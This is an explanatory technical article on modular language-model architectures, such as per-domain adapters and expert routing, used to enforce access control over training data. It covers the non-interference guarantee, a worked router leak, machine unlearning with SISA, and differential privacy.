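# Modular Models and the Control of Information Flow in Machine Learning

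## Background on modules, routing and information flow

A modular model is a machine-learning model with parts that its developers can train, add or remove separately. Most work on modular models aims to save computation or to fit one large model to many tasks. More recent work uses the parts to control which training data can influence which outputs.

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, describe a typical case. A company trains a language model on its own repositories to complete its engineers' code, but each engineer may read only some of those repositories. A model trained on all of them may reveal code that an engineer isn't permitted to see, while one trained only on the repositories everybody may read gives worse suggestions. The company could train a separate model for every combination of permissions,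 but m repositories allow up to 2ᵐ combinations, which is more than a million for twenty repositories. Training one model per repository is feasible, but an engineer who may read five repositories then gets help from only one of them at a time.

A security domain is a set of training data that shares one access rule, and a user's access policy is the list of domains that the user may draw on. In their experiments on code, Tiwari and colleagues treat every GitHub repository as a separate security domain.

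### Why ordinary training mixes the data

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called parameters or weights. At each training step, a program feeds in a small batch of examples, measures the error of the predictions (the loss), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The next batch then starts from the updated weights. After training, each weight is the sum of many small corrections from all the repositories, with no record of what each repository contributed. To remove one repository exactly, the company would have to train again from scratch without it. This procedure, called data filtering, is the reference standard for removal.

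A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, by giving a probability to every possible token. The usual measure of its accuracy is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is then 4: on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

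The company can use perplexity to measure what it loses by leaving out its restricted data. Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text from 50 Reddit forums. The model trained only on public data did consistently worse than the same model after fine-tuning, that is, further training on text from the forums. Perplexity can also indicate a leak. If a model predicts code from a closed repository better than an otherwise identical model that never trained on it, some information from that repository has reached the first model.

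Models can reproduce, as text, some of what their weights retain. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long stretches of published books from commercial models. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave open-source models the opening lines of functions from their training data and compared the completions with those of closely related models without the same exposure. Depending on the model and programming language, the exposed model alone reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word, and 0.3% to 3.4% as differently written code that behaved the same way. A filter searching for copied text would miss this second kind.

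The comparison model matters in such tests because a verbatim match proves little by itself. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a case in which capable models reproduced unseen text about as often as training text because they were copying from the prompt. A company with a modest amount of private code probably faces an above-average risk of memorization and leakage. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets increases this risk, and that smaller models are more prone to it than larger ones.

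### Where modules fit in a Transformer

The Transformer is the standard design for language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer combines the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward layer then transforms each vector separately. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

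A module is a part of the model with its own parameters that developers can train, add or remove separately. The simplest way to create one is to freeze an existing model, so that its weights no longer change, and add a small trainable piece called an adapter. Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023) survey many designs in *Modular Deep Learning*. In a common one, the adapter compresses the vector into a much shorter one, applies a simple non-linear function, expands the result back to full length and adds it to the original vector. Tiwari and colleagues place an adapter of this general kind just before the feed-forward layer in every block.

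LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common kind of adapter. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, so that the layer computes with W + λBA, where λ is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) caution in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that LoRA may be too small to absorb what a model learns from data on the scale of its original training set.

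W never changed, which matters for controlling data. If the company trained an adapter on only one repository, switching the adapter off removes everything the model learned from that repository and restores the earlier model.

A mixture-of-experts layer makes a block modular by replacing its single feed-forward layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and adding a router. For each token, the router scores every expert, selects the k highest-scoring ones, and adds up their outputs with weights that depend on the scores. The purpose is efficiency, since the model can hold far more parameters while each token passes through only a small fraction of them.

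Despite their name, experts do not reliably specialize by subject under ordinary training. Developers usually train all the experts and the router together on all the data, often with an extra rule that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues cite a study in which such models sent words of similar grammar or meaning to the same expert, but whole sentences and phrases did not stay together. Such an expert has learned from every repository, so deleting it would not remove what the model learned from any one of them. Developers who want experts to match bodies of data have to decide during training which data may change which expert.

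### Computation, routing and aggregation

Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues divide the work of a modular model into three functions. The computation function is what each module does to its input. Routing, sometimes called gating, selects which modules process an input. Aggregation combines the chosen modules into one result. The researchers add the training setting as a further dimension, because developers may train modules together with the rest of the model or attach them afterwards.

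Routing can be fixed, when the designer decides in advance which module handles which kind of input, or learned, when a small network learns to choose the module during training. It can also be hard, with each module either on or off, or soft, with every module contributing in proportion to a score. Top-k routing in a mixture of experts lies between hard and soft, because it turns most experts off and weights the rest.

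Aggregation can combine the modules' outputs or their parameters. Averaging outputs means running each chosen module and averaging the results. Averaging parameters means building one merged module and running only that, which takes less compute. The two methods give the same result if the modules are linear, as a single LoRA correction is, but their results generally differ once a non-linear function is involved.

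Suppose the code assistant has three repositories, A, B and C, each with its own adapter, and an engineer may read only A and C. The access policy rules out B's adapter. Routing then selects A's adapter, C's adapter or both, depending on which fit the file the engineer is working on, and aggregation blends the result.

Information from B can reach an engineer even when B's adapter is switched off. If the company trained a router on all three repositories together, B's data helped determine the router's weights and so affects how it chooses between A and C. The weights used for blending can carry information from B in the same way. Tiwari and colleagues reject the ordinary learned router for this reason and require that routing and aggregation use only information from the domains that the user may access.

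### Information flow in computer security

Computer security had a theory for such indirect influence long before language models. The theory addresses a weakness of access control, which Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. A permission on a file restricts who can open it, but does not control where the contents go after a program has legitimately read them. Information flow control tracks the contents by attaching a label to each piece of data, in the simplest case "high" for secret or "low" for public. Information may move from low to high but never from high to low. With more than two labels, information may move only to a place at least as restricted as the one it came from.

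Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, illustrates the difficulty with two variables, a high one called secret and a low one called leak. The instruction "leak = secret" is an explicit flow, and a checker can forbid it on sight. The following program is harder to catch:

```
if secret is even:
    leak = 0
else:
    leak = 1
```

No line copies the secret, yet at the end leak holds the last binary digit of secret. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

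Non-interference is the property that rules out both kinds of flow. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced it, modelling a system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. The test is to remove every command the first group gave from a history of commands and run the machine again. There is no interference if the second group sees the same output both times, for every possible history. The same test works for a set of commands in place of a group of users. If the commands that create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start, that user's output will always indicate that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it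 since.

Smith gives an easily applied version of non-interference for a program with two variables. The program satisfies it if two runs whose starting values differ only in the high variables always end with the same low values. The instruction "secret = leak" passes this test, but the even-or-odd program fails because starting with secret at 6 leaves leak at 0, while starting with secret at 7 leaves it at 1.

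A value computed from several sources needs a label at least as strict as each source's label, so labels tend to become stricter as a computation proceeds. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep. Ordinary training on all repositories is an extreme case, because every weight depends on every repository. Every weight, and every output computed from it, would need a label that admits only people with access to all the repositories. Separate modules let different weights carry different labels.

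Non-interference covers only what the definition counts as visible. Smith describes a program that seems to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is, but on one machine it took twice as long when the secret was 0 because of how the processor's memory cache filled up. Running time and power use are side channels, which are observables other than the output that carry information. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects secrets only relative to a model of what an attacker can observe. Goguen and Meseguer also left aside what people can infer from information they are allowed to have. For example, an engineer may be able to work out a good deal about a closed repository from open code that calls it.

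### Two flows and three aims

Goguen and Meseguer considered whether what one group of users does affects what another group sees. In a language-model service, the corresponding flow runs from one user's input to another party. For example, a server may process several customers' prompts together, and a trace of one prompt might then appear in another customer's answer or its timing. In the code assistant, the flow runs from training data to outputs, so Tiwari and colleagues restate non-interference by varying the restricted data instead of the other users' commands. The two problems need separate remedies, because training one adapter per repository does not keep prompts apart, and a service that fully isolates prompts may still run on weights trained on all the repositories together.

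Papers on modular models also pursue three different aims, often together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lists an engineer's access rights to internal code, the licence terms of copyrighted text, and toxic material that researchers may need but the general public should not get. Roland and colleagues restrict access to virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and to the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for a company's private code.

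One aim is to limit which users benefit from which data. The company with the code assistant has to protect restricted repositories from the engineers who query it, and it succeeds if an answer does not depend on any repository closed to the engineer who asked. It does not need to hide data from the model's developer, because it holds all the repositories and trains the model itself.

Another aim is to let data owners contribute without sharing their data, and withdraw later. Shi and colleagues consider hospitals and financial firms that are not allowed to share their records. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains an expert on its own premises, alongside a frozen public model, and hands over only the expert. An owner can withdraw by having its expert removed. The owner keeps its records, but anyone who holds the expert's weights can try to extract text from them. The owner therefore has to consider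 the developer and the other contributors as well as the eventual users. Owners who worry about this can train their expert with differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record, or one group of records, can change the probabilities of outputs.

The remaining aim is to limit who can use dangerous capabilities. Roland and colleagues want trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, to have a model with its knowledge of virology switched on, while everyone else gets the same model without it. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions that a task requires. A capability is harder to delimit than a repository. General biology texts also contain some virology, so removing every influence of a virology dataset might leave part of the ability in place. A slight remaining influence, on the other hand, might do no harm.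 The restriction works if the model performs poorly on virology and users can't easily restore the ability by fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues therefore let some of the restricted data adjust the shared weights during training. That may be acceptable for virology, but it would break the code assistant's rule that a closed repository must have no effect on the answer.

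## The formal guarantee that restricted data cannot affect an output

Tiwari and colleagues turn the code assistant's rule, that a closed repository must have no effect on the answer, into a mathematical condition. Let D = {d₁, …, dₘ} be the training data, divided into m security domains, and let a be one user's access policy, written as a set of domain numbers. An engineer who may read the first and third repositories has a = {1, 3}. Write M_D(a, x) for the list of probabilities that a model trained on D gives to every possible output when a user with policy a sends the query x. The model satisfies non-interference for a if, for all datasets D and D′ and every query x,

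dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a  ⇒  M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

If two versions of the training data agree on every domain the user may access, then for any given query, both versions produce the same output probabilities, no matter how the other domains differ.

The condition compares probabilities because language models usually pick each token at random, so the same model may answer the same question differently each time. An engineer who repeats a question a thousand times can estimate the probabilities closely, but this reveals nothing about the closed repositories, because their contents don't affect the probabilities. The length of an answer reveals nothing about the repositories either, because the probabilities include the chance of stopping after each token.

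D′ may also leave the closed repositories empty. The engineer therefore gets the same output probabilities as if the company had filtered those repositories out of the training data and run the same training procedure. The condition also covers queries written to trick the model. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues) contrasts this with guardrails, which are meant to stop a model from revealing what its weights contain but which users can often get around. If the system never loads the adapter for a closed body of data, no prompt can draw on that data.

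Tiwari and colleagues also sketch a relaxed version that allows a small, bounded difference between the two sets of probabilities, but they built their design for exact equality.

### One model per access policy

Training a separate model for each access policy, on only the data that the policy allows, would meet the condition. But m domains can require up to 2ᵐ models, or about 1.1 quadrillion for the 50 Reddit forums in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments. Each domain also belongs to half of all possible policies, so with twenty repositories, changing one could require retraining up to 524,288 models. Alabdulkareem and colleagues consider the approach impractical for more than four domains.

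However, 2ᵐ is an upper limit, and a company with 300 engineers has at most 300 policies in force at a time. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) include a version of this approach as one of the designs in *Permissioned LLMs*. They train one LoRA adapter for each combination of domains that some user has access to, and expect far fewer than 2ᵐ combinations in practice. The company still has to train on the same repository many times, and an engineer who changes teams may need an adapter that does not yet exist.

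Segal, Shabtai and Elovici object to training a separate model for each access level for a different reason: each model has much less data to learn from than the organisation holds. Part of that loss comes from the guarantee itself. Under any design that satisfies non-interference, an engineer with access to only one small repository cannot benefit from the others, because any benefit would be an effect on the output. A better design can, however, avoid the repeated training.

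### Three sufficient conditions

Tiwari and colleagues train one expert per domain, which takes m training runs, and combine experts when a query arrives. Their design has to meet three conditions:

- **Parameter isolation:** the data of each domain changes only that domain's expert.
- **Secure routing:** the choice of experts uses only the query, the access policy and information from accessible domains.
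- **Secure aggregation:** the way the system combines the chosen experts also uses only information from accessible domains.

To see why these suffice, imagine two companies with the same base model and the same software. Their training data, D and D′, are identical for every repository that a certain engineer may read and differ elsewhere.

1. Take any repository j in the engineer's policy. Both companies hold the same data for it, dⱼ = d′ⱼ. By parameter isolation, the expert eⱼ depends only on the base model and on that data, so both companies obtain the same expert.
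2. The engineer sends the same query to both. By secure routing, every input to the choice of experts is the same at the two companies, so both systems choose the same experts and give them the same scores.
3. By secure aggregation, both systems then combine identical experts in an identical way. They give the same probability to every possible first token.
4. Suppose the two systems give equal probabilities to every text of t tokens. For any one of those texts, steps 2 and 3 apply again with the text added to the query, so the probabilities for the next token are also equal. The probability of a text of t + 1 tokens is the product of the two, so it is equal as well. Step 3 covers the first token, and the argument extends from there to any length, including the marker that ends an answer.

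The same reasoning applies to a conversation in which the engineer bases each question on earlier answers, as long as the server carries nothing over from other users' sessions.

Step 1 also requires the companies to use the same random numbers for the same repository, because training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data. This requirement could fail if a program trains the experts one after another from a single stream of random numbers. If a larger first repository uses up more of the stream, the second expert starts from a different place in it, and its weights then depend slightly on the size of the first repository. Giving each domain its own fixed random seed avoids the problem.

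The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a router could read a closed repository without using it. They are useful because a developer can check them without understanding what the weights represent. For every stored number that influences an answer, the developer lists the domains whose data went into it. If any list contains a domain outside the user's policy, the proof does not apply.

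### How a learned router leaks

Suppose the engineer may read repositories A and C but not B, and each repository has its own isolated expert. The company has trained a router on all three. For prompts about invoices, the router keeps one score per expert. It converts the scores into blending weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. All the scores start at 0, so each expert starts with a weight of 1/3.

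Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability that the blend gives to the correct next token. For a single example, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability has a simple form. Each expert's score changes by

step size × (its share of the blended probability − its current weight).

Now suppose B contains one snippet about invoices. The experts for A, B and C assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to the correct next token. With equal weights, their shares of the blended probability are also 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. A step of size 1 changes the scores to about −0.033 for A, 0.267 for B and −0.233 for C.

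When the engineer asks about invoices, the system switches off B's expert and rescales the other two weights to add up to 1, which gives A 0.55 and C 0.45. If A's expert gives the token "ledger" a probability of 0.9 and C's expert gives it 0.1, the engineer's model gives it 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.54.

If B had contained a different snippet, for which A's expert gave the correct token a probability of 0.1 and C's gave it 0.3, the two weights would have been swapped and "ledger" would have had a probability of 0.46. Repositories A and C and their experts are the same in both cases. The engineer can therefore tell which of the two snippets B contains, even though B is closed to them and its expert is off. A router that picks only the best expert makes the difference larger, because it chooses A in one case and C in the other, so the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1.

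This example also shows why it matters how a definition treats shared weights. Jayaraman and colleagues define access control by the parameters that produce a response. A domain affects a parameter if training on the domain's data changed it. A response is relevant to a user if the model produced it with parameters affected by the user's domains, together with any that belong to no domain. Taken literally, this definition allows different domains to affect the same parameter. The router's weights above count as affected by A, so the engineer's response would count as relevant even though B affected them too. Jayaraman and colleagues avoid the problem in their designs by giving each domain or combination of domains its own adapter, and they state separately that no response uses an adapter trained on a closed domain. The definition by Tiwari and colleagues rules out the leak directly, because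 changing B changes the output.

### Routing with and without a known domain

Tiwari and colleagues select the k most relevant of the experts open to the user rather than using all of them, because irrelevant experts can make the output worse and each additional expert requires more computation. They propose three routing methods, none of which involves training a router.

The gate-known method applies when the user states the query's domain, as when an engineer is editing a file in repository A. Before any queries arrive, the developer tests every expert on a small held-out text from every domain and stores the perplexities in a table, with a row for each domain and a column for each expert. When the engineer gives the label A, the system looks up row A, ignores the columns of closed repositories, and picks the k experts with the lowest perplexity.

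The table contains information from every repository, but the system uses only some of its entries. Each entry depends on one held-out text and one expert. If both come from accessible repositories for every entry the system uses, gate-known satisfies the condition.

The system removes closed experts before it selects the top k. If it removed them afterwards, an engineer who asked for two experts might get only one when B's expert ranked near the top, and would learn something about B. The system also has to stop if the engineer gives the label of a closed repository, and Tiwari and colleagues specify that it returns an error. Otherwise, an engineer could enter the label B and have the system rank A's and C's experts by how well they predict B's text. If A's expert came first, the engineer would learn that B resembles A more than C.

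Users often can't name a domain, so gate-pairwise estimates it from the text. The system passes the first c tokens of the input through BERT, an older public language model that turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and averages these into one vector for the text. The developer has already computed a vector for each domain from its training data in the same way. The system chooses among the accessible domains by comparing their vectors with the text's vector using cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The system repeats the choice after every r tokens in case the subject changes.

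Similarity of subject does not show how well an expert has learned that subject, and experts with more training data sometimes do better even on less similar text. Tiwari and colleagues therefore add a term for size. If φₙ is the similarity to domain n, the adjusted score is

φ′ₙ = φₙ + λSₙ, where Sₙ = (number of samples in domain n) / (number of samples in all accessible domains).

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.4 in their experiments. It is unrelated to the scale factor in LoRA. Suppose A has 1,000 samples and a similarity of 0.70, while C has 9,000 samples and a similarity of 0.50. Then A scores 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.74 and C scores 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, so C ranks first.

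The denominator must exclude closed domains. If B held 90,000 samples and the formula counted them, A would score 0.704 and C 0.536, and A would rank first instead. The engineer's answer would then depend on the size of B. In Tiwari and colleagues' formula, every number in the comparison comes from the query, BERT or an accessible domain, so gate-pairwise satisfies the condition.

### A leak in the clustered method

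Comparing the query with every accessible domain is slow when there are very many of them. The third method, gate-cluster, shortens the search by dividing the domain vectors into s groups of similar domains in advance. When a query arrives, the system finds the nearest group that contains at least one accessible domain and compares the query only with the accessible domains in that group.

Tiwari and colleagues recognise that a group's centre could reveal something about closed domains, so their system recalculates the centre for each user from only the members that user can access. But the developer forms the groups once, from the vectors of all m domains, so a closed domain can change which accessible domains are grouped together. The paper does not discuss this information flow. The counterexample below is not from the paper, but it follows from the algorithm listed there.

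In this example, a different engineer is allowed to read A and B but not C, and the domain vectors are directions on a flat dial. A points to 0°, B to 40°, and the engineer's query to 10°. The system uses two groups and should choose two experts.

If C points to 50°, it lies close to B, so the sensible division into two groups puts A alone and B with C. Because C does not count for this engineer, the centres are 0° for A's group and 40° for the other. The query at 10° is nearer to A's group, so the system chooses A's expert alone.

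If C points to 170°, it is far from both A and B, so A and B now form one group and C forms the other. The system skips C's group because the engineer cannot access anything in it, and chooses the experts for both A and B.

Only the closed repository differs between the two cases. If A's expert gives some token a probability of 0.9, B's expert gives it 0.1, and the system weights them equally, the engineer sees 0.9 in one case and 0.5 in the other. Gate-cluster therefore does not satisfy non-interference, although the paper presents it as doing so. The leak is small, since it indicates only roughly which accessible repositories the closed one resembles and gives no direct access to its code, but the definition makes no exception for small leaks. Even a leak this small may matter to a company that wants to hide the subject of a project.

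The developer can fix this by forming the groups separately for each policy, using only the domains that policy allows, and storing the result until the policy or one of those domains changes. This satisfies the condition, but the developer must maintain a set of groups for every policy in use.

A repair that takes less computation is to fix s reference directions beforehand using public text, and to assign each domain to the nearest one. Each assignment then depends only on that domain's own vector. With reference directions at 20° and 160°, for instance, A and B both belong to the group at 20° wherever C lies, and the engineer gets both experts in either case. These groups may suit the company's data less well than groups fitted to it. The company could also use gate-pairwise, which Tiwari and colleagues found fast enough for tens of thousands of domains.

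### Routing by the adapters' own responses

Later designs also work without a trained router. *AC-LoRA* describes a corporate chatbot that stores each adapter with vectors for the documents it was trained on. The chatbot selects adapters by the user's permissions and by how similar those vectors are to the query. This method resembles gate-pairwise and passes the same test if each similarity score uses only the documents of one accessible dataset.

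Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, rule out training a router across protected bodies of data, because someone with access to the router might extract information from it. They instead choose a LoRA adapter by the length of the correction it makes to a layer's output for a given input vector. The correction tends to be longer for inputs that resemble the adapter's training data. But calculating every correction in full to find the longest becomes slow when there are thousands of adapters.

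SEQR speeds up the comparison in two steps. A LoRA adapter has two thin matrices, one that compresses the input to r numbers and one that expands the result. Fleshman and Van Durme give all adapters the same random, untrained compressing matrix, so the system compresses each input only once, to a short vector z. They then split each adapter's expanding matrix into a product QR, where R is an r-by-r matrix. Multiplying by Q does not change a vector's length, so Rz is exactly as long as the full correction. The system can compare the lengths of these short vectors and compute the full correction only for the selected adapter. For 1,000 adapters of rank 8 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the comparison takes about 64,000 operations, compared with 66 million for computing every correction.

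The raw lengths were not comparable across adapters. When the adapters shared a compressing matrix, the adapter for one dataset produced the longest corrections on average, whatever the input. Fleshman and Van Durme therefore calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each adapter's correction lengths on its own training data, and score the adapter by (length − μ) / σ.

An adapter's score thus depends only on the query, random numbers and the data of one domain, as secure routing requires. Calibrating the lengths against the average of all adapters would have broken this condition, because data from a closed domain would then have affected the other adapters' scores. The published algorithm compares every adapter in a library, so the company has to restrict the library to the user's own domains before the comparison. Fleshman and Van Durme prove that the short vectors identify the same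 longest correction as the full calculation, which does not by itself establish non-interference.

### Combining the chosen experts

Tiwari and colleagues' main aggregation method runs the chosen experts side by side and averages their probabilities for the next token. Experts that have predicted the text well so far get more weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight of expert j is

P(j | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = P(x₁ … xₜ₋₁ | j) · P(j) / Σᵢ P(x₁ … xₜ₋₁ | i) · P(i),

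where P(x₁ … xₜ₋₁ | j) is the probability that expert j gave to the text so far and the sum runs over the k chosen experts. P(j) is the weight before any text has appeared. Tiwari and colleagues set it to be the same for every expert, so it cancels out. The probability of the next token is then

p(xₜ) = Σⱼ P(j | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · pⱼ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Suppose that, for the engineer with access to A and C, A's expert assigned the text so far a probability of 0.02 and C's expert assigned it 0.005. Their weights are then 0.02/0.025 = 0.8 and 0.005/0.025 = 0.2. If they assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to "ledger" as the next word, its combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If "ledger" does come next, the experts' probabilities for the whole text become 0.018 and 0.0005, and A's weight rises to about 0.97.

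The leaking router's weights came from earlier training on all the repositories. Here the system computes its weights during the query from the text and the chosen experts, all of which belong to accessible domains. The method therefore satisfies the condition for secure aggregation. It also needs no retraining when the company adds or removes a repository.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested averaging the experts' parameters, which takes less compute but was less accurate. The average is weighted by the routing scores, rescaled to add up to 1. In the gate-pairwise example, where A scores 0.74 and C scores 0.86, A's parameters have a weight of 0.46 in the merged expert and C's have 0.54. Parameter merging satisfies the condition if the routing scores do, but if the routing leaks, as in gate-cluster, the merged expert leaks too.

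Alabdulkareem and colleagues avoid weights. They load every adapter the user may access and combine the results in one of two ways. One method compares the adapters' response vectors at each attention layer and keeps the value with the largest absolute size at each position. The other runs each fine-tuned model separately and keeps the highest score that any of them gives to each token. Neither method has anything to train, and both take their inputs only from the loaded adapters, so they also satisfy the condition.

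### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that each domain is a fixed set of data with the right access rule. If someone saves a confidential file from B in repository A, A's expert learns from it, and the file can influence outputs for everyone with access to A, even though the system has followed the rule as written. Organisations that sort their data by hand or by software should expect some of these errors, and modular training does not detect them.

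Copies cause a similar problem even when every label is correct. Programmers often copy code between projects, so a function from B may also appear in A. The definition only requires that the output stay the same when B changes and A, including the copy, is held fixed. A model can meet this requirement, and an engineer who can't open B may still get the function from A's expert. The company has to look for duplicates across repositories before training and decide which access rule applies to each. Lightly edited copies are harder to find than exact ones.

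The base model must also be free of restricted data. A public model may have trained on a repository that was briefly open on the internet, and switching off an adapter does not remove what the base model learned. BERT, if the router uses it, and the vocabulary that splits text into tokens must be free of restricted data too. A vocabulary built from all the company's code might contain a closed project's product name as a single token. Restricted data can also affect settings such as k and λ, though on a smaller scale. Tiwari and colleagues used validation text from all 50 forums to study the effect of k, and a company that chose its settings this way would let closed data affect them. It can keep the guarantee exact by choosing them on public data.

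Restricted information can also leak through later training. Suppose an engineer with access to both A and B accepts a suggestion that draws on both and saves it in A. At the next update, A's expert trains on that text, exposing a trace of B to people who have access only to A. The same leak occurs when developers train one domain's expert on synthetic data from a model that has learned from another domain. The company can prevent this by labeling each output with all the domains in the recipient's policy, as classical information flow control would, but this leads to label creep.

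The guarantee holds for each policy separately. If one engineer may read A and another may read C, they can share their answers and learn from both. Each answer depends only on the domains open to its recipient, so the two still can't learn anything about a repository that is closed to both. This protection isn't enough for organisations that keep two bodies of data apart because the combination is sensitive.

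Users must also be unable to change their own access policy. In Jayaraman and colleagues' design, a surrounding system checks each user's credentials and attaches the list of permitted domains to the query, so the user never handles the list. Anyone who could add a domain to the list would gain access to that domain's expert without attacking the model. Alabdulkareem and colleagues regard this dependence on a surrounding system as an advantage, because the language model is then as secure as the permission systems that organisations already run.

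A program can implement its algorithm incorrectly, so Jayaraman and colleagues also propose an audit. An auditor sends a query about some domains as a user with access to them, then sends it again as a user with access only to other domains. The system passes if the first response is better by at least a set margin. This can reveal a serious mistake, such as a server that loads the same adapter for everybody. It would probably miss the router that changed a probability from 0.46 to 0.54, since authorised users would still get much better responses. A test closer to the definition is to alter one closed domain, rerun all of the training with the same random seeds, and check that the probabilities for an unauthorised user have not changed. Even then, the auditor can try only some of the possible changes and queries.

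Finally, Tiwari and colleagues' definition covers the output's probabilities and the point at which it ends, but no side channels.

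## Guarantees from splitting data across many models

Two older methods, SISA and PATE, train separate models on separate data, as Tiwari and colleagues do with their experts. But in both, every user gets an answer based on all of the models. SISA reduces the computation needed to delete a record exactly, while PATE limits how much any one record can affect an answer.

### Deleting a record exactly

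*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines deletion in terms of probabilities because training is random. Deleting a record from a trained model is exact if each possible resulting model is as likely as it would have been had the model been trained without that record from the start. Data filtering meets this definition but requires a full training run for each deletion request.

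SISA stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the N training records at random into S shards.
2. Each shard trains its own model, and the models exchange no updates.
3. Each model receives its shard in R slices. It trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint after each step.
4. The S models answer a query by majority vote.

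To delete a record from slice 7 of a shard, the developer reloads the checkpoint saved after slice 6 and repeats the later steps without the record. That checkpoint and the other shards' models never depended on the record, so the new ensemble doesn't depend on it either.

The voting rule must not depend on the record either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a controller to weight the models' votes, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would need retraining if someone deleted a record it had learned from. The learned router in a modular model would need retraining for the same reason.

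If requests arrive one at a time and are equally likely to affect any shard, the expected number of records to retrain on for K requests is

E[C] = (N/S + 1/(2S) − 1) · K − K²/(2S).

If 100,000 records are split evenly across 20 shards, handling 10 deletion requests one at a time means retraining on about 49,988 records in total. Retraining a single large model after each request would process 999,945 records, about 20 times as many.

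The saving is smaller if the company collects requests and handles them together. It then retrains each affected shard once, and the expected number is

E[C] = N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K.

Ten requests now require retraining on about 40,116 records, compared with 99,990 for one full retraining. Sixty requests require retraining on about 95,300 records out of 99,940, because they affect nearly every shard. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the benefit disappears when there are about three times as many requests as shards.

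Dividing a shard into R slices reduces the average computation needed to retrain it to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the original. Ten slices reduce it to 70%, and no number of slices can save more than a third, because the last training steps process the most data and almost every deletion requires repeating them.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling deletion requests in batches. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from photos of house numbers. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes, it was only 1.36 times as fast. The batch formula predicts speed-ups of about 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 from the shards alone, so much of the difference between the datasets comes from the number of requests.

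Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on the shopping records and house numbers, but by more than 5 when the number of shards rose above 20. The drop was much larger on ImageNet, where a single model had the correct label among its top five predictions for 92.87% of photos. SISA lowered this by an average of 16 points with majority voting, or 12 with averaged probabilities. With 20 shards, each model trains on only about 64 photos per class.

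Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduced the drop in accuracy from sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet model to a 100-class task using ten shards, top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. This is encouraging for the code assistant, whose adapters also start from a public model.

But random shards would work poorly for the code assistant. By the batch formula, deleting a repository of 60 files would mean retraining almost all of the 20 models, and until then every engineer would get answers influenced by those files. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to a similar problem, making an image classifier forget a whole class. With one adapter per repository, the company can delete the repository's adapter without any retraining.

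### Differential privacy and the noisy vote

Differential privacy limits a record's influence from the start, so it doesn't depend on anyone asking for a deletion. A randomized procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs O,

Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ.

δ is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the ratio limit. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, one record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the record was in the data can become at most 52.5% sure. With ε = 2, the maximum is 88%. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that limiting a record's influence is not the same as deleting it, since the influence is zero only if ε is zero, and then the model can't learn from the data at all.

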